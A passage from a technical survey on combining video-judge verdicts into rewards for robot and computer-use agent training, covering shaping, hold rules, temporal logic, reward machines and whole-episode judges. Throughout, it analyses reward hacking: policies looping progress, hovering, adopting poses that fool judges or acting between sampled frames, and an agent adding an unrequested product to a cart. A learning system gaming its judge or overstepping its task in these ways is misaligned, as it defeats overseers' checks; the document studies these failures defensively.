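$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy can't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. The policies that were best under the task's own reward are therefore still best, which is the guarantee that Xu and colleagues cite.

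The proof depends on several conditions that a video reward can easily break. The rule must subtract losses in full and use the same discount as the training algorithm. If the reward is the plain change in progress and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that raises its progress from 0.3 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.3 ten steps later still gains about 0.05 in discounted reward. The potential must depend only on the current state, whereas many video judges' scores also depend on what happened earlier. The potential must also be 0 at the end of the episode, so the last step subtracts whatever progress the robot has accumulated.

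That last condition is easy to overlook when progress gains are the only reward. If the rule subtracts all the progress at the end, every policy gets the same total and the robot has nothing to learn from. If the robot keeps its final progress, the total ranks episodes by how they end, and the guarantee no longer applies. Shaping can therefore only make a sound judgment of task success easier to learn from, not replace it.

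Researchers studying mathematical reasoning in language models had earlier considered whether to reward levels or changes. A common method was to reward each step of a solution with the probability of reaching the right answer from there. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued for rewarding the change in that probability instead, citing Ng, Harada and Russell.

In one example, a step from a promising partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker one raises it by 0.20. Choosing steps by level, meaning the chance of success after the step, keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Levels can also reward filler. If a strong solver has a 90% chance of success both before and after a step that restates the question, a level reward gives that step 0.9 and a change reward gives it 0.

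Setlur and colleagues show that when the probabilities of success describe the policy in training, rewarding changes in them leads to the same update as rewarding only the final answer, which fits the telescoping argument. They therefore measured changes in the success rate of a different policy, one that succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. With these rewards added to the reward for a correct answer, training needed five to six times fewer samples than with a conventional model that scored only finished solutions.

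### Judges that miss a retreat

Subtracting losses works only if the judge scores them in full. Some progress models compare two frames and directly estimate the change between them. If such a model scores a robot's advance as +0.5 and the matching retreat as −0.3, each loop of advancing and retreating adds 0.2 to the reward, even though the rule subtracts losses. A judge that gives one score for the video so far can also fail if it counts continued activity as progress and raises its score with every loop.

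Wu and colleagues tested for this by playing expert demonstrations forwards and backwards. In the table below, a forward result of 1 means the score rose steadily as the robot worked, and a backward result of 1 means it fell steadily as the reversed video showed the work being undone. A negative result means the score tended to move the wrong way. TOPReward uses a general-purpose model to assess whether the video shows the task completed. eVTA₀ is Wu and colleagues' own model, which estimates the probability of success.

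| Judge | LIBERO, forwards | LIBERO, backwards | Meta-World, forwards | Meta-World, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

TOPReward's score tended to rise as the robot undid its work, so even signed gains would have rewarded the undoing. Robometer tracked forward progress best on LIBERO but was less consistent on the reversed videos. A reversed demonstration is smoother than a real slip or drop, so these results may not apply to losses of progress during training.

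The difference between Robometer and eVTA₀ comes partly from what they learn to predict. Robometer learns to predict progress from successful demonstrations. Its labels, much like SOLE-R1's, rise evenly with time and fall in stretches played backwards. When Liang and colleagues left out the backward stretches, Robometer's average score gap between successes and failures on unfamiliar robot videos shrank from 0.32 to 0.15.

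eVTA₀ learns from a policy's own attempts, including the failures, and needs no progress labels. At the last step of an attempt, its training target is the outcome. At each earlier step, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes after seeing one more observation. Information about the outcome gradually spreads back through the episode in this way.

Each team illustrates the difference with an episode that favours its own model. In Wu and colleagues' example, a robot almost places a bowl in a drawer, moves away, partly recovers and finally fails. eVTA₀'s score rises, falls, rises and falls again, while Robometer's stays high after the retreat. But Liang and colleagues show Robometer's progress score dropping sharply when a robot drops a marker near a pen holder. Two selected videos aren't enough to show which kind of model handles retreats better.

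The backward-video test is broader, but it doesn't isolate the choice of target either, because the two models had different training data. Wu and colleagues trained eVTA₀ on 1,600 policy attempts per benchmark. They fine-tuned Robometer on 400 demonstrations and 452 failures that they made by disturbing the robot's actions. Giving Robometer more realistic failures might have narrowed the gap.

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with each reward for 6,400 episodes. On the longest LIBERO tasks, eVTA₀ raised success by 10.8 percentage points, while Robometer lowered it by 13.8 and a reward for final success alone lowered it by 1.4. These results come from a single random seed.

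In principle, a robot should gain less from undoing and redoing work if it is scored on success probability instead of progress. If it drops a cube that it can easily pick up again, its progress may fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but its chance of eventual success may fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. A rule that rewards only gains would then add 0.05 per loop instead of 0.5. Wu and colleagues avoid even that because they don't reward gains. Their reward for each clip is $p_i - 1$, so every loop lowers the total, and the clips with low scores lower it the most.

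Hovering is harder to rule out. Suppose a robot holds an object above its target, and the model estimates a 95% chance of success because earlier policies usually went on to release it properly. Holding still for 40 clips brings a total penalty of only 2. A successful release ends the penalties, but a failed one that lowers the probability to 20% brings a penalty of 32 over the same 40 clips. If a release has a 70% chance of working, the average penalty for letting go is 9.6, so the robot scores better by never trying. The 95% estimate is wrong for a policy that has learned to hover, though it was accurate for the earlier policies.

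Updating the model as the policy changes can correct such errors. Wu and colleagues tried this on a real robot, retraining eVTA₀ on 50 new attempts after a first round of policy training. The final policy picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and placed it on a plate in 42 of 50 trials, compared with 36 for a policy trained with a fixed model that had learned from the same total number of attempts. On a shuttlecock task, the results were 43 and 39. These differences are small for 50 trials, and the researchers don't attribute them to less hovering.

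Retraining discourages hovering only if the new attempts count as failures. But Wu and colleagues give a failed attempt a label above 0 if it resembles a successful one, because some attempts run out of time just before completion. An attempt in which the robot hovers above its target until time runs out could also resemble a successful one and keep a high score.

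## Requiring success to last or steps to come in order

Under the any-clip rule, a single clip judged successful earns the full reward. An endpoint rule also needs only one such clip, but it must be the last. Stricter rules give the reward only if success lasts for several clips or the steps of a task happen in the right order. These rules prevent many accidental rewards but also reject some real successes, and they do little about mistakes the judge makes consistently.

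### Hold rules

A hold rule needs only a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one when a clip gets a yes, and returns to zero when a clip gets a no. If success may come at any time, the episode earns its reward once the counter reaches $m$. If success has to last until the end, the counter must be at least $m$ after the last clip.

Rewarding success that holds for $m$ clips in a row anywhere in the episode suits an event that takes time, such as balancing a ball for two seconds. It doesn't suit a task defined by its end state, such as fitting a gear, because a robot could leave the gear on its peg for $m$ clips, then knock it off and still get the reward. For these tasks, the rule should require success to hold at the end of the episode.

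The graded version of a hold at the end is the lowest score in a final window:

$$R = \min_{N-m < i \le N} p_i.$$

With $m = 2$, the episode in which the gear falls off scores 0.1 and the one in which it stays on scores 0.7. The minimum reaches the threshold $\theta$ exactly when all $m$ clips get a yes, so thresholding it is equivalent to the hold rule. Used directly as the reward, the minimum depends only on the worst clip. If the robot's arm hides a fitted gear in one of the final clips, the episode may score 0.3, while an episode in which the robot hovers and every clip scores 0.7 gets 0.7.

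Engineers already train real robots with hold rules. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), automatic detectors give a reward of 1 and end the episode when they signal success. In a picking task, the arm must stay above a set height with its gripper closed for five consecutive steps. In a balancing task, the ball must stay near the centre for ten consecutive frames. Both rules accept a hold at any point in the episode.

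### The price in missed successes

Suppose again that a judge wrongly accepts 2% of the clips from failed episodes, and that it recognises a finished task in 90% of the clips that show one. In the table below, all errors are independent, each episode has 50 clips, and the last ten clips of a successful episode show the finished task.

| Rule | Failed episodes that pass | Successful episodes accepted |
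|---|---|---|
| Any clip | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Two in a row, anywhere | 1.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Three in a row, anywhere | 0.04% | 99.5% |
| Last clip | 2% | 90% |
| Last three clips | 0.0008% | 73% |
| Last five clips | Almost none | 59% |
| At least two of the last three | 0.12% | 97% |

A run of three false yeses can start at any of 48 clips, and each start has a chance of $0.02^3$, or eight in a million, which gives the 0.04%. Most of the benefit comes from requiring the second yes. Accepting a run anywhere in the episode rejects almost no real successes here, because the finished task is in view for ten clips and any three correct yeses in a row are enough. If it were in view for only five clips, the rule would accept 87% of successes.

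Requiring success in all of the last three clips rejects many more successful episodes, because one missed clip is enough to reject an episode, and $0.9^3$ is only 73%. If the errors are purely random, this requirement makes the reward worse. Gupta and Joshi's factor $J$, which measures how much of the learning signal survives random errors, is 0.88 for the last clip alone and 0.73 for the last three. The reason to require all three is to exclude cases that aren't random errors, such as a cube that is on its target in the last clip but still sliding.

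Accepting two yeses out of the last three clips raises $J$ to 0.97, but it also accepts an episode in which the gear is on its peg for two clips and falls off in the last. Requiring a yes in the last clip and in at least one of the two before it closes that loophole. This rule accepts 89% of successes and 0.08% of failures.

### From clips to seconds

The number $m$ means little until the designer converts it into time. If each clip has $w$ frames, each starts $s$ frames after the previous one, and the camera records $r$ frames per second, then $m$ consecutive clips cover

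$$H = \frac{w + (m-1)s}{r} \ \text{seconds}.$$

Three consecutive seven-second clips in Du and colleagues' work cover 21 seconds. Three consecutive eight-frame windows in WMPO cover only ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second, because each window starts one frame after the previous one. Similarly, five consecutive control steps take half a second on a robot that runs at ten steps per second, but a tenth of a second on one that runs at fifty.

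Even $H$ is an upper limit on how long the result must last. If the judge accepts any clip that ends in success, the first clip needs to show success only in its final frame. The result may then last little more than $(m-1)s$ frames, which is 14 seconds for the long clips and a tenth of a second for the short windows.

Overlap also weakens the protection against false positives. When eight-frame windows slide by one frame, a single misleading frame appears in eight windows in a row, so it can satisfy a three-window hold by itself. The first and last windows share no frames only if

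$$m \ge \frac{w}{s} + 1,$$

which means nine windows in this case.

The right holding time depends on how quickly a false success would disappear. In the pushing task that Gürtler and colleagues recorded, the goal zone is 4 cm across. A cube sliding through the middle at 10 cm per second leaves after 0.4 seconds. A one-second hold would reject that cube but accept one sliding through at 3 cm per second.

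*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained robot policies can hold a successful position for a final second. The paper's system turns a written task description into a complete reinforcement learning set-up, including the reward. In the lifting task, the object must be more than 4 cm up and within 5 cm of its goal throughout the last second of a five-second episode. In the reaching task, the robot gets three targets for four seconds each, and the tip of its arm must stay within 10 cm of each target for the final second. A policy passes if it succeeds in at least 16 of 20 episodes.

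The simulator supplies exact positions, so this hold doesn't reject successes that a judge failed to see. Je-Gal and colleagues also don't use the criterion in training, but they do check the generated rewards for a related fault. Their checklist fails a lifting reward that is given only once, when the object crosses the target height. All ten lifting set-ups from their system counted as sound, but only four produced a policy that met the criterion.

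### Errors that last as long as the hold

The 0.04% in the table is correct only if errors are independent, but the lighting, camera angle and gripper position change little from one clip to the next. Suppose the judge still wrongly accepts 2% of clips, but each wrong acceptance has a 50% chance of being followed by another. Three in a row then occur in about 12% of failed 50-clip episodes, roughly 300 times as often as with independent errors.

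Requiring success to hold through the last three clips is safer, because every episode that passes would also pass on its last clip alone. Correlated errors can therefore never push the false-positive rate above 2%, and in this example it is 0.5%. If the judge tends to miss a finished task in all three clips or in none, the share of successes that the rule accepts rises from 73% towards 90%.

Errors that a policy can learn to cause are a bigger problem. Suppose it finds a pose that the judge misreads as success in 90% of clips, such as one where the gripper hides an empty peg. Staying in that pose passes a three-clip hold 73% of the time, as often as a real success does. A longer hold would also reject both at the same rate.

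Requiring success to last does not filter out mistakes that persist. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward, Lee and colleagues' judge, frequently gave its top score of 5 while a robot in a cluttered scene was handling something other than the target bowl. This mistake can last as long as the robot holds the wrong object. Similarly, the wrong drawer that Luo and colleagues' policy learned to open would stay open however long the rule required success to last.

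Waiting helps against persistent errors only if it changes what the judge can see, for example because the gripper has opened and moved away.

### Averaging the highest scores

The top-$k$ mean is stricter than the maximum but much easier to pass by accident than a hold, because its clips can be scattered. This is true even in the strictest case, where all $k$ clips must get a yes. If each of the 50 clips in a failed episode has an independent 2% chance of getting a yes by mistake, the episode contains at least two yeses 26% of the time and at least three 8% of the time. It contains two in a row 1.9% of the time and three in a row 0.04% of the time.

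Averaging is more lenient still, since a high score can make up for a low one. With $k = 2$ and a threshold of 0.5, a single clip that scores 1 is enough even if every other clip scores 0.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, train policies with a top-two mean. The work appeared in November 2026, a year after WMPO, and two of its authors, Fangqi Zhu and Song Guo, also worked on WMPO. The general scheme is the same as WMPO's. The main contribution is a more accurate world model, and the any-clip rule has given way to the following procedure:

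1. The world model generates 240 frames, which is 12 seconds of video at 20 frames per second.
2. The classifier receives the task instruction and windows of eight frames from a front camera and a wrist camera. The first window ends at frame 64, and each later one ends four frames after the one before, which makes 45 windows. The 512-frame videos of the longest tasks have 113.
3. The episode's score is the average of the two highest window probabilities. The two windows "need not be adjacent".
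4. The episode earns 5 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For each group of simulated tasks, the team chose the threshold that gave the best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for successes and for failures, on 500 recorded episodes.

The two highest-scoring windows can be far apart or adjacent. Adjacent windows share four of their eight frames, so the same fifth of a second may produce both high scores. Either way, the second window doesn't show that the result lasted.

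On 500 test videos from the simulator, this procedure missed 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures (11%). If those errors were independent, about 60% of groups in which all eight attempts failed would contain at least one false positive, which training would reinforce. Liu and colleagues don't compare the top-two mean with any other rule, so it isn't clear whether using the maximum would have accepted more failures, or whether requiring success to last would have accepted fewer.

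They did check the reward during training, which few studies do. At three points in one run, they replayed the policy's actions from the world model in the simulator and compared the outcomes. Macro-F1 was 70% at the start and 86% after 50 rounds. Both figures were below the 93% implied by the counts on simulator videos, partly because the world model makes its own mistakes. But if the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, macro-F1 should have fallen rather than risen.

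The tests on a real robot are also encouraging, because they required results to last. For example, a bottle had to remain upright after the gripper withdrew. Average success on four tasks rose from 31% before reward training to 51% after it, with 200 trials for each policy. Training with the same reward model in a less accurate world model reached 39%. So on these tasks, the reward rule produced more lasting results even though it did not require them. Most of the tasks end with the robot letting go of an object that is already stable, so there was probably little to gain from flicker.

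### "Eventually", "always" and "eventually always"

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. It can express rules that require success to last and rules that require steps to come in order, using the same notation. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends a version called signal temporal logic for evaluating robots. Each formula gives a yes or no for an episode, plus a number called robustness that measures how far the episode is from the boundary between yes and no.

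The numbers come from two operations. "Eventually" takes the highest value over time, and "always" takes the lowest. Applied to the clip scores of the two gear episodes, they give:

| Statement about success | Formula | Gear falls off | Gear stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually | $\max_i p_i$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Always | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eventually always | $\max_i \min_{j \ge i} p_j$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
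| Eventually, for two clips in a row | $\max_i \min(p_i, p_{i+1})$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always during the last two clips | $\min(p_{N-1}, p_N)$ | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Subtracting the threshold $\theta$ from each score turns it into a robustness value, which is positive when the episode satisfies the statement.

In an episode that ends, "eventually always", which requires the robot to reach success and never lose it, reduces to the endpoint rule. The minimum from clip $i$ onwards includes the last clip, so it can't exceed $p_N$, and choosing $i = N$ gives exactly $p_N$. A designer who wants success with the gear to last for a set time has to write that length into the formula, as in the last two rows.

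Robustness also needs care as a reward. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot pushes a bowl across a table, and its arm should stay clear of the table while it does so. The formula requires the arm's height $z$ to exceed 0.25 whenever the contact sensor reads above 100. An "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so the robustness is

$$\min_t \max(100 - \text{contact}_t,\; z_t - 0.25).$$

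The sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing, so runs where the robot never touched the bowl scored about 80. Runs where it did the pushing scored close to 0, or below 0 if the arm dipped too low. The researchers used the measure for evaluation, where a person can interpret the two clusters of scores. Used alone as a reward, the measure would give the highest reward for leaving the bowl untouched. The formula also mixes sensor units with units of height, so the size of a score depends on which half of the formula produced it.

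An ordered task combines the two operations across two questions. In the earlier cup example, with $a_i$ and $b_j$ now standing for scores instead of verdicts, adding sugar and then serving earns

$$\max_{i<j} \min(a_i, b_j).$$

Suppose the sugar scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the serving scores are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, so the robot served the cup and then added sugar. The formula gives 0.2, which is below the threshold. But a robot that serves the cup without sugar, adds some, and serves it again also satisfies the formula. To exclude that, the designer needs to add the operator "until" and require that the robot not serve the cup until it has added sugar.

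### Rules that keep track of stages

A program can check such a formula with an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them as clips arrive. The cup task needs four states: no sugar yet, sugar added, served correctly, and served without sugar. A reward machine is an automaton with a reward attached to each move. The counter in a hold rule is also an automaton, with one state for each number of yeses in a row. The policy should receive the current state as an input, because two identical camera images may call for different actions in different states.

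Rewarding each completed stage gives the policy more feedback than rewarding only the end, but it can make leaving a task unfinished score higher than completing it. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a robot on a grid that must collect an orange flag and a blue flag within 25 steps and avoid a yellow one. Each flag collected earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. One policy takes 10 steps to the nearer blue flag and then runs out of time, for a discounted reward of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Another completes the task by taking 16 steps to the orange flag and 4 more to a different blue flag, but earns only $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34$.

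Adding a penalty for each step without progress makes matters worse. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, the best of three policies then walks straight into the yellow flag, which ends the episode after five steps and gives a return of −0.69, compared with −1.33 for completing the task. If the success rate stays too low during training, their proposed fix adds a large amount, 100 in the example, to the recorded distance between every unfinished stage and the goal. Reaching the first flag then shortens the distance by 1, and reaching the second shortens it by 101.

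All of this assumes that the machine receives correct verdicts. If the judge makes mistakes, an ordered rule accumulates false positives much as the any-clip rule does. If the judge wrongly detects each step in 2% of clips, independently, a two-step rule passes 26% of 50-clip episodes in which neither step happened. If the robot completes the first step in clip 10 and then does nothing, the rule passes 55% of episodes, because it needs only one false positive for the second step in the remaining 40 clips. Requiring each step to hold for two or three clips would help, within the limits of any hold requirement.

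Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) studied reward machines under such errors in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Their system, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from experience instead of receiving it from a designer. It also tracks a probability for each state instead of a single current state. In one task, an agent on a grid of 108 cells has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. Only two cells have a coffee machine, so even if the agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, a coffee detection is correct only 65% of the time.

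Keeping probabilities worked better than converting each detection to a yes or no. With sensors at 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 performed well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the system could not learn a machine. An earlier method that treated every detection as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

Two results are directly relevant to judges that score long videos. First, when every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, Prob-IRM did better than a correct machine written by hand. Parac and colleagues attribute this to small probabilities of having finished, which added up at every step in the correct machine until the episode ended too early. These probabilities built up more slowly in the learned machine. Second, with sensors at 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did less well with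 four, and mostly failed with five, because the chance of an error-free record falls exponentially as the sequence grows.

Correlated errors are a problem here too. If the agent stays in the cell where its sensor reported coffee, it gets the same reading at every step, and the system counts each one as new evidence. After three identical readings, the estimated probability that the agent has found coffee has risen from 65% to 96%, although the agent has learned nothing. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. A video judge that misreads a motionless scene would produce the same false confidence, and a policy rewarded for it would have an incentive to keep still.

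Prob-IRM has an advantage over a video reward. It assumes that the true outcome is certain whenever an episode ends, for example because a person is supervising, and uses those outcomes to correct the machine. Training from video usually uses a judge because nobody is available to supply the true outcomes.

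## Letting one judge watch the whole episode

The rules so far combine verdicts from a judge that sees part of the episode at a time. A designer could instead show one judge the whole video and ask whether the robot did what the instruction required. This removes the hand-written formula, but the judge still has to turn many frames into one verdict, and nobody can see directly how it does so.

### What a full view adds

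A judge that watches the whole episode can detect that the robot served the cup before adding the sugar, or that it fitted the gear and then knocked it off. It can also detect that a glass fell over during the episode, even if the final scene looks tidy. The designer can state the requirements in words and change them by editing a sentence. The prompt for RoboJev, Chen's open-weight judge, requires the robot to complete the instruction by the end of the attempt and counts a dropped object as a failure. The judge also has only one chance to wrongly accept a failed episode, as it does under an endpoint rule.

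There is some evidence that the earlier frames help. Chen tested RoboJev on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots absent from its robot training data. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time when RoboJev saw ten frames, compared with 78% when it saw only the final frame. Quevedo and colleagues found a similar improvement when they gave GPT-4o whole videos instead of two frames.

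### What falls between the frames

A judge that "watches the whole episode" usually receives a small sample of still images. RoboJev takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, including the first and last, and adds the final frame from any other camera. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces each video to 16 frames before its judge scores it. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, gives 32 frames to GPT-5.

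If $K$ evenly spaced frames include both ends of an episode lasting $T$ seconds, the gap between them is

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{K-1}.$$

An event that lasts $d$ seconds, where $d$ is less than $\Delta$, and happens at a random time falls between two frames with a probability of about $1 - d/\Delta$. For a 60-second episode:

| Frames | Who uses this number | Gap | 1-second event missed | 5-second event missed |
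|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chen, for the commercial models compared with RoboJev | 20 s | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | Chen, for RoboJev | 6.7 s | 85% | 25% |
| 16 | Guo and colleagues | 4 s | 75% | 0% |
| 32 | *OSCAR* | 1.9 s | 48% | 0% |

Shorter episodes have smaller gaps between frames. The imagined episodes in *VLAW* last up to 20 seconds, so 16 frames would be at most about 1.3 seconds apart. But a judge that works clip by clip can see many more frames. Du and colleagues kept one frame per second, so scoring every clip of a 60-second episode would use about 60 frames, six times as many as RoboJev takes from its main camera.

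The harm from gaps between sampled frames depends on the task. If the task only requires an end state, gaps matter little as long as the sample includes the last frame, but some samples omit it. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) numbers a video's $N$ frames from zero and selects frames $\lfloor iN/16 \rfloor$ for $i = 0, \dots, 15$. The last selected frame comes fifteen-sixteenths of the way through, so the judge would not see the final 3.75 seconds of a 60-second episode. The loss is probably minor when comparing world models, as the paper does. But if the same sample were used for a reward, a robot could drop the object after the last selected frame and still get full credit.

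Between sampled frames, the judge can miss a brief success, such as a bell ringing, or a brief violation of a demand that must hold throughout the episode. Chen lists contact, spillage and recovery among the brief events that RoboJev may miss. A policy could also exploit a fixed sampling pattern. If every episode has the same length and the policy can track time, a robot could drag a mug across a forbidden surface between sampled frames and lift it whenever a frame is sampled. This is a deduction, and no published experiment appears to show a policy learning it. Sampling frames at random would remove the pattern. If a violation lasts 6 seconds of a 60-second episode, ten independently chosen frames catch it with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

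Sampling more frames per second narrows the gaps between them, but the judge may not benefit from the extra frames. In *RoboJudge* (2026), which tests models as judges of generated robot videos, GPT-5.5's overall correlation score was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight. A smaller model improved between two and four frames per second and then stopped improving.

### The rule inside the judge

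A judge that receives frames $x_1, \dots, x_K$ computes a single score,

$$p = f(x_1, \dots, x_K).$$

The function $f$ now replaces the consolidation rule. If it depends only on $x_K$, the judge applies an endpoint rule, even if its prompt describes a different one. If one frame that looks like success is enough to produce a high score, the judge applies something close to the maximum rule. And if $f$ ignores the order of the frames, it can't distinguish a gear that went on and came off (empty peg, fitted gear, empty peg) from one that stayed on (empty peg, empty peg, fitted gear), because both sequences contain the same images.

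Several video judges make little use of the order of events. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut generated videos into six segments, shuffled the segments, and checked whether models scored the original above the shuffled version. People chose the original every time. The best of nine reward models scored the original higher in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine did so in 50% or fewer, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, reached 58.9% with eight frames per video. With more frames, the best reward model reached 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 got worse. Training on pairs of this kind raised accuracy on new videos to between 85% and 90%, so the weakness comes at least partly from what the models had learned.

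These models were rating the quality of generated videos, not judging whether a robot had finished a task, and newer general-purpose models may do better. Shuffling is also an imperfect test. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that the state of the objects can reveal the true order even after shuffling. For example, beads on the table show that the spill has already happened.

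A model may also rely on very few frames, which *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) calls "temporal hacking". The paper treats learning to describe a video as a reinforcement learning problem in which the model earns reward for producing text that matches the caption. The true goal is to describe everything that happens, but many captions describe only what a few frames show, so a model can earn the reward from those frames alone.

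The paper measures how far a caption permits this shortcut. Let $\ell$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the caption's words, which is lower when the model predicts them better. The temporal perplexity of a video and its caption $x$ is

$$\text{TPL} = \ell(x \mid \text{one frame}) - \ell(x \mid \text{all frames}).$$

A score near zero means one randomly chosen frame predicts the caption about as well as the full video. Models trained on higher-scoring data did better on video benchmarks and spread their attention over more frames. When the scores were low, adding data did not improve performance.

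The proposed remedy is training data that forces the model to use many frames. Detection and tracking programs record where each person or object is, what it looks like and what it does. The model receives some of these details from randomly chosen frames and has to reconstruct the subject's whole path. Adding this data raised the score on MVBench, a test of video understanding, from 54.6 to 58.8. However, the same amount of ordinary video data raised it to 57.7, so most of the gain may have come from more video. On another benchmark, VideoMME, the score fell from 53.4 to 52.6.

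This work is about training video models to describe scenes and answer questions. It did not test judges or train robots, so it bears on rewards only indirectly, because many judges start from general video models and may inherit their shortcuts. The measure would be easy to adapt by comparing the probability a judge assigns to the correct verdict when it has all the frames with the probability it assigns when it has only one. A small difference could mean either that the judge ignores most frames or that one frame is enough for those episodes.

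Even a correct answer does not show that a model followed the events. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count events in simple animations. At one frame per second, it reliably counted up to 12 lasting changes of state when they came no faster than one per second, but it could not reliably count even a single brief blink. On videos of a bouncing ball, raising the frame rate to four per second increased correct counts from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the F1 score for how well its reported event times matched the real ones fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. A robot judge with the same weakness might recognise that a drawer is open but miss that it briefly slid shut.

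Such failures also occur with short videos. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 describe a video of about three seconds in which a robot opened a drawer, its description stopped before the drawer opened, with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp" the handle.

Training data also shapes the hidden rule. About a fifth of RoboJev's 52,598 training episodes were labeled by commercial models that were given only four frames of each video, so events between those frames could not affect the label. Chen also created failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with the wrong instruction. The shortened videos should train the judge not to report success before the task is finished, but they contain no examples of finished work being undone. Some of the real robot failures in the training data may include such examples.

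### Accuracy and a stricter yes

RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 held-out episodes from the SO-101 robot arm and 78.2% on the unfamiliar robots and laboratories. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and 77.8% with only four frames. The models also differ in other ways, but their similar scores suggest that events between those four frames rarely decided the outcome of these episodes, as one would expect when the recorded policies had not trained against the judge. Chen built a version of RoboJev that supplies rewards but has not measured its effect on training, and warns that a policy could exploit its errors.

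In *VLAW*, Guo and colleagues generate 500 imagined episodes per task, keep those the judge accepts, and train the policy to imitate them alongside real successes. They checked the judge on 40 episodes they had labelled by hand. When it answered only yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. About a third of the accepted episodes were therefore failures, which the policy would have learned to imitate.

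They now accept an episode only when the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced false positives. After two rounds of training, average success on five real-robot tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only real successes, so the accepted episodes evidently helped.

A higher threshold makes the judge stricter but doesn't change which frames it sees. The judge still misses any event that falls between those frames, and it still passes a misleading scene that scores 0.95. A higher threshold also doesn't specify how long a success must last. Guo and colleagues count a stack of blocks as a success only if it stays upright for a short period, but they ask the judge whether the robot completed the instruction. The judge can learn the time requirement only from the labels in its training data.

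### Long runs on a computer

Agents that operate computers raise the same problem, since a run may take hundreds of steps and a brief dialog box can determine the result. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge, ExeVRM, that receives the instruction and one screenshot per step, but not the agent's reasoning or action record. It accepts up to 100 screenshots and samples longer runs evenly, so it would receive about every third screenshot from a 300-step run.

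To fit so many detailed images into the model, the researchers use two filters to remove parts that carry little information. One drops large uniform areas, such as a blank background. The other drops any patch that is almost identical to the last kept version of that patch, so a toolbar that never changes appears only once, but a menu that opens for one step is kept.

The 8-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM reached 84.7% accuracy on 789 runs, about half of them successful, and recognised 87.7% of the successes. Seed-2.0 Pro, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, reached 80.3% accuracy and recognised 74.7% of the successes. But these figures imply that ExeVRM wrongly accepted about 18% of failed runs, compared with about 14% for Seed-2.0 Pro. ExeVRM would therefore leave more failures for an agent to exploit if used as a reward, despite its higher overall accuracy.

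Song and colleagues conclude that video works better than a few screenshots, but their results without training are mixed. On runs recorded by people using Ubuntu, the untrained model behind ExeVRM scored 69.0% with the full video and 58.5% with the first and last screenshots plus a detailed action history. On Mac and Windows runs, it scored 66.5% with the video and 78.2% with the screenshots and history. Training raised the video scores to 84.0% on Ubuntu and 89.0% on Mac and Windows.

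ExeVRM gives one verdict on the outcome. It can also mark when the first error occurred, which helps to diagnose a failure, but it does not score the quality of the work separately. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, do score it separately. Their Universal Verifier breaks the judgment into steps:

1. A model writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. This keeps it from fitting the criteria to the agent's behaviour.
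2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the $k$ most relevant ones for each.
3. The system examines those screenshots and awards points for each criterion. Where they contradict the agent's account, the screenshots take precedence.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested. In one run, the agent was supposed to compare delivery times but also put the product in the shopping cart.
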